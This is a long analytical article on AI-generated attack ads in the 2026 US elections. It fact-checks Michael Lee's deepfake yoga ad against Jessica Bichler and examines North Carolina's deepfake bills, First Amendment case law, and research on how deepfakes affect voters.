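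There is almost no evidence that the group supports Bichler. When WHQR asked Lee for his source, he sent a screenshot of what appeared to be a web search result, with the group's name above two links. One led to NGP VAN, whose data software Democratic campaigns use, and the other to Bichler's launch party at a brewery on 27 January. The "2/26" in the ad seems to be the date of the search, but a viewer would more naturally read it as the date the group endorsed her or published something about her.

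Bichler said she "had never even heard of that group" before she saw the ad, and she suspected a glitch in the search results. This is plausible because Google shows a single site name above links to a domain, even if many organisations have pages there. If the Quaker group and Bichler's campaign had pages on the same domain, the group's name could have appeared above her party invitation by accident. That would explain the screenshot, but nobody has confirmed it.

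WHQR searched Bichler's promotional materials and campaign finance records for any other connection and found none. It emailed Lee twice asking for further evidence, and he offered only the screenshot. The American Friends Service Committee did not respond to WHQR's repeated attempts to reach it. As a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of tax-exempt charity, it may not endorse or oppose candidates, so backing Bichler would have put its tax exemption at risk.

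WHQR called the claim "flimsy" and probably false. If anything, that is generous, because the narrator says "groups" and Lee's campaign could not show that even one supported her.

Even if the group had really supported Bichler, that would not have shown that she agreed with it, because candidates often receive help from organisations whose views they only partly share. Bichler told WHQR that she believes in "fully funding local law enforcement" and in giving the justice system what it needs to keep criminals behind bars. She did not comment on immigration.

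### The claim about socialists

The narrator also says that Bichler was "recruited to run by socialists". This time the on-screen reference, "Strict Scrutiny, 2/16/26", is to a real podcast, which covers the Supreme Court and legal culture. *Strict Scrutiny* belongs to Crooked Media, a progressive company founded in 2017 by former aides and speechwriters to Barack Obama.

In the 16 February episode, co-host Kate Shaw asked listeners to support Bichler and explained how Bichler had come to run. Bichler was a listener who had heard on the show about a candidate recruitment programme run by Vote Save America, and had filled in an online form "not knowing where it would lead". Crooked Media launched Vote Save America in 2018. It is now an independent political action committee but remains closely associated with the company. Campaign finance records show that Vote Save America gave Bichler's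 committee $6,800, the legal maximum.

"Recruited" is therefore a fair word, although Bichler contacted Vote Save America first. The group encourages people to run for office, and it helped her after she responded. WHQR noted that the Democratic caucus in the state Senate is also involved in recruitment, and that a campaign for a major state seat takes far more than filling out an online form.

The donation equaled about 4 percent of what Bichler had raised by mid-year, too little to make her dependent on Vote Save America. By then, Lee had received $6,800 from each of about 40 people, according to WHQR's analysis of the region's fundraising.

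"Socialists" is much harder to justify. Lee did not answer when WHQR asked whether he meant the word loosely, as some conservatives use it for much of the left, or was linking Vote Save America to the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). WHQR thought actual democratic socialists would probably dislike the pragmatic politics of *Pod Save America*, Crooked Media's best-known podcast. Lee offered no evidence that Bichler's recruiters belonged to the DSA, as Zohran Mamdani does.

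Some viewers will treat the word as routine partisan exaggeration. But almost half of New Hanover County's voters are unaffiliated, and a moderate who watches the ad casually could conclude that a radical organisation chose Bichler. Reading the podcast transcript would correct that impression, but few people look up a reference that appears briefly on screen.

### What the disclaimer leaves out

Lee's ad had a disclaimer about its use of AI, unlike nearly three-quarters of the AI-edited ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list. Lee, who had co-sponsored an unsuccessful state bill to require such disclaimers, told WHQR that he added his "because it's the right thing to do".

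The disclaimer is accurate and easy to understand, but it applies only to the "silly video clips", so viewers can't learn from it whether the narration is true.

| Part of the ad | Is it accurate? | Does the disclaimer cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bichler leading the class | Invented scene, but she does own a yoga studio | Yes |
| Bichler in the impossible pose | Invented | Yes |
| Groups that would defund the police support her | Probably false | No |
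| An outside organisation recruited her | Largely true | No |
| Her recruiters were socialists | Misleading, unless "socialist" covers much of the left | No |

The same would be true of the notices that other states require. New York's required wording, that a video "has been manipulated", is also about the pictures. The claim about the police would have been just as doubtful if Lee had made the whole ad with a photograph of Bichler and no AI.

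A joking disclaimer might make viewers less careful. Seeing that the sponsor is frank about the pictures, they may assume he is equally frank about the rest of the ad. The on-screen references encourage that assumption because they look like evidence. No study has tested whether this ad has that effect.

Viewers could see at a glance that the AI-made pose was fake, but checking the ad's claims took far more effort. WHQR had to contact both candidates, obtain Lee's screenshot and search campaign records to find out what "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26" meant. Lee told WHQR in a statement that the ad "didn't deceive anyone". That is probably true of the pose, but a viewer could recognise it as fake and still believe that a group hostile to the police was backing Bichler.

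### The cease-and-desist letter

Bichler's side sent Lee a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that has no force unless a court backs it. She told WHQR that the letter addressed the "completely unfounded" claims about the American Friends Service Committee, and she also pressed Lee to retract them. Lee told Port City Daily, a local news site, that his team was "looking into it", but about a week later Bichler said she had received no response. On 28 August, the Wilmington television station WWAY covered the dispute in *N.C. Senate candidates clash over controversial campaign ad* (Alonso, 2026).

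It made sense to focus on the alleged support because whether a named organisation backed Bichler is a question of fact, whereas a court would probably treat "socialist" and "totally bonkers" as opinion or insult. A lawsuit would still have been difficult because Bichler, as a candidate, would have had to meet the *Sullivan* test of knowing or reckless falsehood, and a misread search result looks more like carelessness than lying. The letter could have strengthened her case if Lee kept running the ad after receiving it. There is no public sign that he retracted the claim or that she sued.

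Local stations may have been unable to reject the ad for being false. Federal law bars stations from censoring ads by state or federal candidates once they have sold them time. That ban would have covered this ad if Lee's voice or picture appeared in it.

### A costly and hostile district

Lee's district covers most of New Hanover County, and both parties have fought hard for it. In 2016, the state Republican Party paid for ads attacking the Democrat Andrew Barnhill. Lee told the StarNews, a Wilmington newspaper, that he had not authorised them and had asked the party to stop. His own committee paid for the Bichler ad, and he acknowledged approving it, so he could not distance himself from it in the same way.

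Lee himself objected to campaign ads in 2022, when his Democratic opponent, Marcia Morgan, ran ads accusing him of using his political position to benefit clients of his law practice. The ads said he had secured the city's approval for a large development over its planners' objections. Lee asked a court to block some of the ads, and his lawyers sent cease-and-desist letters to the television stations WECT and WWAY (WHQR, 2022). Morgan had to admit that one ad was "not based in actual fact". Carolina Journal's *Defamation lawsuit over controversial political ad in NC Senate race settled* reported the settlement.

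The two candidates spent more than $3 million that year. Transparency USA, a website that tracks money in state politics, lists $1,905,582 raised by Morgan and $1,506,085 by Lee in the second half of 2022. Much of the money came from the parties. Morgan recorded $272,000 from the state Democratic Party on one day in September, according to Port City Daily (2022).

Two years later, Republicans began advertising for Lee in July with a $2.28 million purchase, according to Axios' *NC GOP pours $5.6 million into three swing state Senate seats* (2024). That August his Democratic opponent, David Hill, sent a cease-and-desist letter to Lee and the Republicans' Senate campaign fund over mailers that said Hill, a doctor, "strongly supports sex change surgery for kids". Hill's lawyer called such statements "false and misleading", Carolina Journal reported. Lawyers for Lee and the fund replied that the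 ads were factual, according to WHQR's *Attorneys for state senate candidates Hill and Lee spar over attack ads* (2024). WHQR's *A closer look at campaign finance in Cape Fear region* (2024) reported that Lee won again.

Bichler's letter made 2026 the third election in a row in which one candidate for the seat had used lawyers to challenge the other's advertising. The race was also by far the most expensive legislative race in the region that year, according to *Cape Fear region General Assembly candidates raised roughly $6 million* (Keith, Reith and Schachtman, 2026). The district's campaigns had been producing disputed claims for years before AI gave Lee a new way to ridicule an opponent.

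### Likeness and deception

Bichler objected to the pictures as well as the claims. "Seeing my likeness moving around like that on screen was disconcerting," she told WHQR. She found it "incredibly creepy" that Lee had the power to make her body and voice do anything he chose, and felt comfortable using it. She called deepfakes the "theft of a person's likeness to build a fantasy about her" and said that if Lee had something to say about her, he should have the courage to say it without a deepfake.

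Lee replied that it matters whether an ad deceives people, not whether a computer was used to make it. He wrote that nobody should use AI to convince voters that a real person said or did something they didn't. He called the image of Bichler a caricature because "no human body can be twisted like that", and pointed out that she doesn't speak in the ad.

Lee has the stronger argument about whether the pictures are deceptive. WHQR's columnist, who loathes AI-generated content, agreed that nobody was likely to think the ad was real. By Lee's standard, the pictures of Ossoff in a beauty salon are much worse, because a viewer could easily believe them. The accusations in Lee's ad also come from a narrator rather than from Bichler, so they do not sound like a confession, unlike those in Mike Collins's fake Ossoff speech.

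But Bichler's objection does not depend on anyone being fooled. Most people would be upset if a stranger circulated a lifelike video of them in a humiliating pose, even if it was labeled as fake. Lee's answer addresses whether voters might be misled, but not whether he should have used her body this way at all.

Lee can still argue that people who run for office have to put up with ridicule. Cartoonists have long given politicians grotesque bodies without asking permission, and few people call that theft. Ad-makers also choose unflattering photographs, take remarks out of context and edit footage so that an opponent seems to react badly. Some of those methods mislead viewers more than showing Bichler in an impossible yoga pose does.

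The disagreement, then, is about whether realism matters. Bichler and many of the people WHQR spoke to felt that creating new imagery of someone was fundamentally different from distorting an existing photograph or video. An unflattering photograph records something that happened, and a cartoon is plainly a drawing, but AI video can look like a recording of the person's own body while showing whatever the sponsor wants. WHQR judged that the ad reproduced Bichler far more faithfully than any cartoon or doctored video could.

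Party loyalty may also affect who objects. In 2024 an AI-generated ad attacked Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. WHQR's columnist could not recall anyone in either party worrying about the use of Robinson's likeness. That ad differed from Lee's because its graphics were crude and it used inflammatory things Robinson had really said. Still, anyone who thinks it is wrong to animate a candidate without consent should object to both ads.

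### Film crews, posters and a thesis

Bichler also accused Lee of choosing to support the data centres that power AI over the people who work in Wilmington's film industry, which dates from the 1980s. She told WHQR that instead of hiring a skilled local crew, "he decided to buy AI slop."

The argument about jobs has some force because Lee had raised enough money to afford a crew, but it has little to do with whether the ad treated Bichler fairly. She could have made much the same objection about her likeness if Lee had hired local workers to film an actress impersonating her. WHQR doubted that Lee's critics would have liked a dramatic re-enactment any better.

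The candidates clashed over the ad at a forum in Wilmington on 3 September, according to *N.C. Senate candidates Lee, Bichler clash over AI ad* (Smelser, 2026). They also discussed film incentives and data centres, two policy disputes in the campaign that overlapped with Bichler's complaint about the ad. Later that month, the Associated Press included the race in its national coverage of AI attack ads, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

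In October Lee called on Bichler and the Democratic Party to denounce what he described as a false, "crude" and illegal "smear campaign" against him. They condemned the posters that someone had put up on private property, but continued to criticise his record on regulation (Schachtman, 2026, *State Senator Michael Lee and Dems agree to denounce ‘vandalism’*).

In the last full week of the campaign, Lee then criticised an excerpt from Bichler's 2011 master's thesis at the University of South Carolina. Her spokesperson called the criticism "just another desperate move from a clearly terrified Lee campaign", according to *A week out from election, State Senate District 7 candidates spar* (Schachtman, 2026). Bichler was still discussing the AI ad the day after she beat Lee, in an interview covered in *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory, controversial AI ad* (Smelser, 2026).

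## North Carolina's bills and the free speech dispute over banning deepfake ads

North Carolina had no law on AI in campaign ads in 2026, so Michael Lee could have aired his yoga ad without a label. State legislators had been proposing such laws since 2024. Some bills would have required a disclaimer, one would have punished deceptive deepfakes, and one would have banned AI from political advertising. Lee told WHQR that the state should "regulate the deception, not the tool," but Jessica Bichler objected to deepfakes of real people even when nobody is fooled. Both candidates supported disclaimers.

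### Senate Bill 88

Senators filed Senate Bill 88, which Lee co-sponsored, in February 2023 as a bill about absentee ballots that did not mention AI. A Senate committee replaced the whole text and added the AI section on 20 June 2024, according to the bill history in UNC School of Government's *Various Elections Changes* (2024). WHQR described the bill as a disclaimer bill from three years earlier, but that date fits only the original filing, not the AI section.

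The new text also required counties to use software to check signatures on absentee ballots, which is probably why it split the parties. WHQR's *A bill would require disclosing the use of A.I. in North Carolina* (2024) reported a party-line committee vote. One speaker praised the AI section but wanted to test the signature checks first. LegiScan's *NC S88* lists 20 sponsors, all Republicans, and a Senate vote of 28 to 19 on 26 June. The House sent the bill to its rules committee that day and took no further action.

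The House passed its own disclaimer bill the same week, but it stalled in the Senate's rules committee, as UNC School of Government's *Require Disclaimer/Use of AI in Political Ads* (2024) shows. The House bill was broader than the Senate's. According to Axios' *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads* (2024), it covered phone calls, texts and emails, and applied to any political ad created with AI, misleading or not.

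Senate Bill 88 covered only print, radio and television ads. Sammons, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *Senate Bill 88*, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan staff, explain that an ad made with generative AI would have needed a disclaimer if the generated content did any of the following:

- appeared to depict a real person doing something that did not happen
- aimed to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue
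- gave voters false or misleading information

The fake yoga class in Lee's ad meets the first condition. The ad easily meets the second, because a television ad calling his opponent "totally bonkers" was meant to hurt her chances. The staff analysis mentions no exemption for satire and no test of whether viewers would believe the pictures, so the fact that the pose was impossible would not have excused Lee.

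Lee's "You guessed it!" label would not have satisfied the bill either. The bill prescribed a fixed sentence disclosing that a sponsor had "edited or created" the content with generative AI, and made omitting it a Class 1 misdemeanour, the second most serious kind in the state. Lee would have had to replace his joke with the official wording, but he could have run everything else unchanged.

### House Bill 934

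WHQR also described a bill against deceptive deepfakes that a bipartisan group of House members had filed "earlier this year". It quoted House Bill 934, which members filed in April 2025. BillTrack50 lists ten Democratic and four Republican sponsors, and the last action it lists is the bill's referral to the House's election law committee on 6 May 2025.

A House committee narrowed the bill that same day. The first version covered any recording made to deceive that appeared to show someone saying or doing something they had not, according to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summaries* (2025). The amended text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025), still requires intent to deceive, but it covers only fakes so convincing that "a reasonable person would not know that the depiction is false". It also excludes works of satire, parody, commentary or criticism from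 its definition of a deepfake.

Creating, distributing or commissioning a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted would be a Class 1 misdemeanour if the purpose was to harm that person, injure a candidate or influence an election. Victims could also sue for at least $10,000 or for $1,000 each time someone redistributed the deepfake, whichever was greater. If a court counted every share on social media, a video shared 5,000 times could cost its maker $5 million.

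The amended text makes it doubtful that the bill would cover Lee's ad, although WHQR thought it probably would. No reasonable person would believe that Bichler had coiled her leg around her arm, and the ad is an obvious parody labeled as using AI. The opening seconds of the yoga class could pass for real, so a prosecutor might have a stronger case there, but would still have to prove intent to deceive and overcome the parody exemption. The bill would not cover the doubtful claim about the American Friends Service Committee, because the narrator makes it and the bill applies only to false depictions of a person speaking or acting.

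North Carolina does punish some AI-made images. *House Bill 934*, another staff analysis (McCraw, 2025), explains that in 2024 the legislature extended its laws on private sexual images and sexual extortion to cover AI-generated images. Those laws do not cover non-sexual images, such as a picture of a candidate doing yoga.

### A ban on the tool

A bill that House members did file in 2026 went much further. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026), or House Bill 1161, would have barred candidates, parties and political committees from using AI in any political ad, including "writings", which would have made it illegal to send a fundraising email that a chatbot helped to draft.

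Lee's ad would clearly have been illegal under this bill. The bill exempts parody and content openly labelled as AI, but only for people with no connection to a campaign or political action committee. Besides a misdemeanour conviction, his committee would have faced a fine of ten times what the ad cost to make and distribute, and a two-year ban on soliciting donations. North Carolina elects its state senators every two years, so a conviction could have stopped his fundraising for the whole next campaign.

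| | Senate Bill 88 (2024 text) | House Bill 934 (amended text) | House Bill 1161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Disclaimer on some AI-made ads | Ban on deceptive deepfakes | Ban on AI in political ads |
| Must the fake be convincing? | No | Yes | No |
| Exemption for parody | None in the staff analysis | Yes | Only for people outside campaigns |
| Lee's yoga ad | Legal with the official wording | Probably legal | Illegal |
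| Last recorded action | House rules committee, 26 June 2024 | House election law committee, 6 May 2025 | House appropriations committee, 4 May 2026 |

House Bill 934 comes closest of the three bills to Lee's principle of regulating deception. House Bill 1161 regulates the use of AI, so it would have penalized using a harmless AI-generated street scene as well as a fabricated confession.

North Carolina had another chance to regulate AI in campaign materials in 2026. An early version of House Bill 958, a large and contentious elections bill, contained disclosure rules, but Carolina Public Press (2026) reported in June that the bill's drafters had removed them, along with sections on petition signatures and ranked choice voting. The House approved the bill by 62 votes to 47 on 4 August, and Governor Josh Stein vetoed it (Ballotpedia, 2026), so the rules would have failed even if they had stayed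 in the bill.

North Carolina ended 2026 with no rule on AI in campaigns. Senate Bill 88 had expired with the previous legislature, and House Bills 934 and 1161 will lapse when the new legislature convenes in January 2027.

### Where the caricature defence stops

Lee's defence depends on the pose in his ad being physically impossible and on Bichler not speaking. An ad that showed an AI-generated Bichler standing at a lectern and promising to cut police budgets would have neither feature, so it would be unacceptable by Lee's own standard.

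The AI images in the race's mailers are a less obvious case. Voters who did not know what Bichler looked like could have mistaken an AI-generated image of a stranger for a real photograph of her. How much that matters depends on what the woman in the image is doing, which Bichler did not describe.

Convincing fakes seem to have been rare in North Carolina's campaign. Four days before the vote, Sheppard (2026) wrote in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election* that people had feared plausible imitations of the candidates, but that the state had mostly seen "weird, wild, or ham-handed" uses of AI.

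### What other states do

WHQR, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 31 states had passed laws on AI-generated political messages by late summer 2026. Twenty-eight of them, including New York, required some form of disclosure, and three banned certain deepfakes. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes*, citing the same organisation in August, reported that about 29 states had laws in effect. Neither outlet explains the difference, but it may be because courts have overturned laws in California and Hawaii.

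Some disclosure laws cover the video or image file as well as what appears on screen. Colorado requires a record of AI use in the metadata, which is information stored in the file that viewers do not normally see. This record could help a platform or investigator, but it would not inform someone watching the ad on television.

The three bans differ mainly in when they apply:

- **Minnesota** makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the person's consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. The ban applies once absentee voting has begun, and in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention.
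- **Texas** passed its ban in 2019. It covers only video, and only in the 30 days before an election.
- **Maryland** has a year-round ban. Only the state can enforce it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, so a candidate there cannot sue under it.

Texas's law was of little use to Vikki Goodwin, who filed a criminal complaint over Dan Patrick's football ads. This may be because she filed it before 4 October, when the law's 30-day window before the general election began.

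Montana and Virginia take another approach, closer to what Bichler wanted. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* explains that a candidate in either state can sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a company would sue over its trademark. Laws of this kind treat a person's face and voice somewhat like property, so it matters less whether viewers were fooled. Some states with such laws exempt political campaigns.

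### Why the First Amendment makes bans difficult

The US Constitution does not let governments punish a statement merely because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely said he held the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Governments can still punish particular kinds of falsehood that cause recognised harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation.

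Courts are even more protective of speech during campaigns, because punishing political lies requires officials to decide what counts as a lie, and those officials may support one of the candidates. When a law singles out political speech for its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Judges often conclude that a rebuttal would work. In 2014 the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota used this reasoning to strike down a state law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions.

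John Coleman, legislative counsel on AI at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, starts from the same principle. He told WHQR that people can dislike an AI-made ad "without wanting the government to come in and regulate it." He argued that the printing press, photography and radio also let bad speech spread faster, and that the remedy was more speech.

Coleman accepts that defamation law covers some misuse of AI. A fabricated speech that damages a candidate's reputation is the clearest example. But defamation law doesn't cover fakes that lose a candidate votes without harming her reputation. For example, a deepfake of a candidate announcing that she has dropped out of the race might not be defamatory.

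Parody is another obstacle. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine ran a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that nobody could have taken it as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, ruling that a public figure cannot collect damages for a hurtful parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that meets the *Sullivan* test.

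That ruling is a serious problem for Bichler's argument about dignity. She found the video of herself creepy, but Falwell had good reason to be disgusted too. She could answer that the *Hustler* piece was text, whereas Lee's ad reproduced her moving body, and that the court has never ruled on a lifelike AI video. WHQR's columnist made a similar argument to Coleman, suggesting that the brain might process a realistic AI image differently from a cartoon. Coleman was sympathetic but replied that this would treat the mere use of AI as "de facto defamation."

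### Whether a disclaimer is compelled speech

Coleman also objects to mandatory disclaimers, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. An important precedent is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money they collected had reached the charities. The Court did so even though the information was true and donors might have wanted it.

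Supporters of disclaimers have a strong precedent too. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend money on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld the federal requirement that political ads state who paid for them. A short AI notice is much like a sponsor's notice, and it helps voters judge what they are seeing.

Unlike a sponsor's notice, however, an AI notice comments on the message rather than identifying the speaker. Wording such as New York's, that a video "has been manipulated", could make an honest ad seem dishonest or spoil a joke. A narrow law requiring a modest, neutrally worded label would probably stand a better chance in court than one that forced satirists to put prominent warnings on their work.

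WHQR's columnist ended up closer to Coleman on bans but disagreed with him about disclaimers, as did both Lee and Bichler.

### Too little time to answer

Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the consumer group's list of state bills it supports, argues for regulation on the practical ground that somebody could release a deepfake days or hours before an election "with no time to debunk it". That weakens the idea that more speech is the remedy, because a rebuttal only works if voters hear it before they vote.

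Defenders of bans can also argue that a convincing deepfake is closer to impersonation than to ordinary lying, because it presents an opponent's accusation as the candidate's own admission. In *Alvarez*, even the justices who voted to protect the lie about the medal accepted that the government may punish people for impersonating its officials. A law limited to realistic fakes, deliberate deception and the last weeks of a campaign would still let people make the same accusation in their own voices.

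In answer, Coleman told WHQR that in practice such laws let a candidate or official take an opponent to court, where a judge may block the content while the campaign is still going on. Both sides can therefore point to the shortage of time, since nobody can properly answer a convincing fake that appears on the last weekend, and a judge who mistakenly blocks a parody that weekend cannot undo the damage.

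He also warned that many bills would apply to "you, me, and Grandma", meaning ordinary people who share content. House Bill 934 would apply to anyone who distributes a deepfake, but only if they do so knowingly and for a harmful purpose. Georgia's failed bill exempted ordinary citizens.

### The California and Minnesota rulings

The most important California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos, posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive media about candidates in the 120 days before an election, and Kohls sued.

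AB 2839 allowed parody only if it carried a label in type as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill his entire screen. On 2 October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He agreed that California had an interest in protecting its elections, but found that the law reached well beyond defamation and that counter-speech was a less restrictive remedy. He also held that the label requirement for parody compelled speech.

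In August 2025 Mendez struck down the law. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The case did not cover California's separate requirement that political committees label their AI-made ads.

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, published in June 2026, still lists California's law as overturned, along with one in Hawaii, and attributes both outcomes to the lack of an exemption for satire. This oversimplifies the California case, because the law allowed satire with a label, and the required size of that label was part of the reason the law was overturned.

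Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared his Harris video. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino declined to suspend the law, on grounds other than its constitutionality. She ruled that Kohls lacked standing to sue because he labelled his videos as parody and no reasonable person would believe them, so he was in no real danger of prosecution. She also found that Franson had waited too long after the law passed to claim that she needed urgent relief. An appeals court upheld the decision later that year.

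Musk's company X filed its own lawsuit against the Minnesota law in April 2025, arguing that the threat of criminal penalties would lead platforms to take down lawful posts. The ban was still in effect in August 2026, according to Axios.

The different outcomes suggest that it matters whether a law covers only convincing fakes. Minnesota's law does, so a parodist like Kohls could not challenge it, whereas California's law applied to his videos unless he labelled them. The amended House Bill 934 resembles Minnesota's law in this respect. But the Minnesota rulings do not settle whether a state may punish someone whose deepfake fools people.

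North Carolina would also have to deal with a precedent involving its governor. In 2020, when Stein was running for re-election as attorney general, his campaign aired an ad blaming his Republican opponent, a district attorney, for untested rape kits. The opponent complained, and prosecutors considered charges under a 1931 law against spreading false "derogatory reports" about candidates. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional, partly because it could punish true statements and singled out speech about candidates.

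House Bill 934 avoids the first defect because a deepfake is false by definition. The second is harder to avoid because one clause applies specifically to people who want to injure a candidate or influence an election. Legislators could reduce the risk by dropping that clause and relying on the bill's general ban on deepfakes meant to harm the person shown, which would still cover most deceptive attack ads.

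## What is known about the effect on voters

Ossoff, Hochul and Bichler all won, but 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, including many whom no prominent AI-edited ad had attacked, so their wins do not show that the ads failed. Experiments, which are better evidence, suggest that a deepfake changes people's opinion of its target about as much as the same attack in an older format, which is usually not much.

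### Three wins in a Democratic wave

With 87 percent of the estimated vote counted, Ossoff led Collins by 59 to 41 percent, or about 673,000 votes, which was more than the number of ballots left to count (AJC, *Georgia U.S. Senate Election Results 2026 Live Vote Counts*, 2026). He had won the seat by only about one point in the January 2021 runoff, and Trump narrowly carried Georgia in 2024 (Dixon, *Ossoff holds key Georgia Senate seat for Democrats*, 2026). Supporters at Ossoff's election night party also celebrated the election of a Democratic governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms (Mitchell, *U.S. Sen. Jon Ossoff cruises to reelection over Republican Mike Collins*, 2026).

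Hochul beat Blakeman by about 20 points, or 1.2 million votes, roughly three times her margin in 2022. A Siena poll in August had put her lead at 10 points. Campbell (2026), in *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters*, reports that Hochul raised her share of the vote in all 62 counties and won eight that she had lost in 2022, including Blakeman's own Nassau County. But a 20-point win is not unusual for a New York Democrat when Trump is president. Andrew Cuomo won by 23 points in the 2018 midterms.

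Blakeman received nearly 87,000 fewer votes in Nassau and Suffolk counties than the Republican Lee Zeldin had in 2022, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul beating Blakeman in Nassau, Suffolk*. These Long Island suburbs were where linking Hochul to Mamdani seemed most likely to work. If the videos won over voters there, they did not win over enough to offset his other losses.

In North Carolina, Bichler took a seat that Lee had won by 51 to 48 percent in 2022 (WHQR, *Incumbent Republican Michael Lee wins tough race for State Senate District 7*, 2022) and held in 2024. The size of her margin is unclear. Schachtman (2026) noted in *Election 2026* that several races in the region could be close enough for recounts, and that Democrats also swept New Hanover County's school board and commissioner races.

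In North Carolina, the Democrat Roy Cooper won the US Senate race by 19.7 points, and his party gained four seats in the state Senate and 22 in the state House, according to Carolina Forward's *North Carolina demands a new direction* (2026). Carolina Forward is an advocacy group that welcomed the result, but the political scientist Michael Bitzer described a similar landslide in *A Historic Bloodbath* (2026). He added that Democrats had won the Senate race in Texas by 12 points. The winner there, James Talarico, had been the target of several of the year's best-known AI-edited ads.

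| | 2026 result | Previous result | Other results in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, US Senate | Ossoff 59%, Collins 41%, with 87% counted | Ossoff by about 1 point (2021 runoff) | Democrat elected governor |
| New York, governor | Hochul by about 20 points | Hochul by about 6 points (2022) | Democrat won governorship by 23 points in 2018, the last midterm under Trump |
| North Carolina, Senate District 7 | Bichler defeated Lee | Lee won in 2024, and by 3 points in 2022 | Democrat won US Senate race by 19.7 points |

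### Why a result cannot isolate one ad

Measuring an ad's effect requires knowing how the same people would have voted without it. Comparing polls from before and after it aired doesn't show this, because other parts of the campaign change too. The polls of these races are also poorly timed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's October poll had Ossoff ahead, but the salon ads had begun in early September. Blakeman had been posting AI videos since January, so Siena's August poll came after most of them. The North Carolina race is for a state legislative seat, and pollsters rarely publish surveys of a single legislative district.

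Trump influenced the vote much more than the ads did. In an October Marist University poll that Campbell cites, 47 percent of likely voters in New York said their vote for Congress was mostly a vote against him. The same poll found that 41 percent had a favourable impression of Hochul, while a Siena poll that week found 51 percent. That ten-point gap between two respectable polls is larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from a series of online videos.

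Ordinary political ads have very small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, and published the results in 2020. On average, seeing an ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. A pollster comparing one poll before an ad with another after it would need to interview roughly 80,000 people each time to detect a 0.7-point shift reliably.

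A campaign can better measure the effect of its ads by choosing at random where to run them. In 2006 Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists do this with about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2011 that the television ads had a strong effect that mostly disappeared within about a week. If attack ads fade as fast, the forklift ad of early September would have needed constant repetition to affect the vote in November. There is no public sign that anyone ran such a test on the Georgia, New York or North Carolina ads.

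None of the people Campbell quotes brings up the AI videos, so their explanations don't help much either. Hochul told a conference in Puerto Rico three days after the vote that New Yorkers wanted her to "keep fighting to deliver affordability". Mike Dawidziak, the Republican strategist who had doubted that linking her to Mamdani would work, summed up the Democrats' message as "We're not him", meaning Trump. Grace Mausser, a leader of the city's Democratic Socialists of America, credited Mamdani's support for Hochul and pointed to higher turnout in parts of Brooklyn and Queens.

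Smelser reported that Bichler talked about Lee's ad after her win, but there is no public sign that Lee, Blakeman or Collins blamed AI for his defeat or said he would have done worse without it. A losing candidate could still have gained or lost a few votes because of an ad, so the defeats alone don't establish the claim in the headline of Javaid's post-election article that AI-generated ads "didn't sway voters".

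### Deepfakes against older forms of attack

An experiment can compare the effect of a deepfake with that of the same attack in another form by randomly assigning people to see one or the other. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, a 2025 paper by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, reports two experiments with 5,750 American participants. In the first, participants browsed an imitation news feed. Some saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others encountered the same scandal as an audio clip or text.

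Nearly half of the people who saw the deepfake video believed that the false scandal had happened, but about as many believed it after hearing the audio or reading the text. The video was also no better than the audio or text at making people dislike Warren.

Barari and colleagues first released their results in 2021, so their deepfakes predate the video generators that campaigns used in 2026. More realistic video might widen the gap, but an earlier study suggests that realism adds little persuasive power. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages as either real footage or a written transcript. People were more likely to believe that the events in a video had taken place, but the videos were only slightly more persuasive than the transcripts.

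A viewer can believe that Ossoff really gave the fabricated speech, in which he says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, and still vote for him because she agrees with him about health insurance or because the alternative is Collins. Most voters in a Senate race prefer one party strongly enough that one more reason to dislike its candidate will not change their vote.

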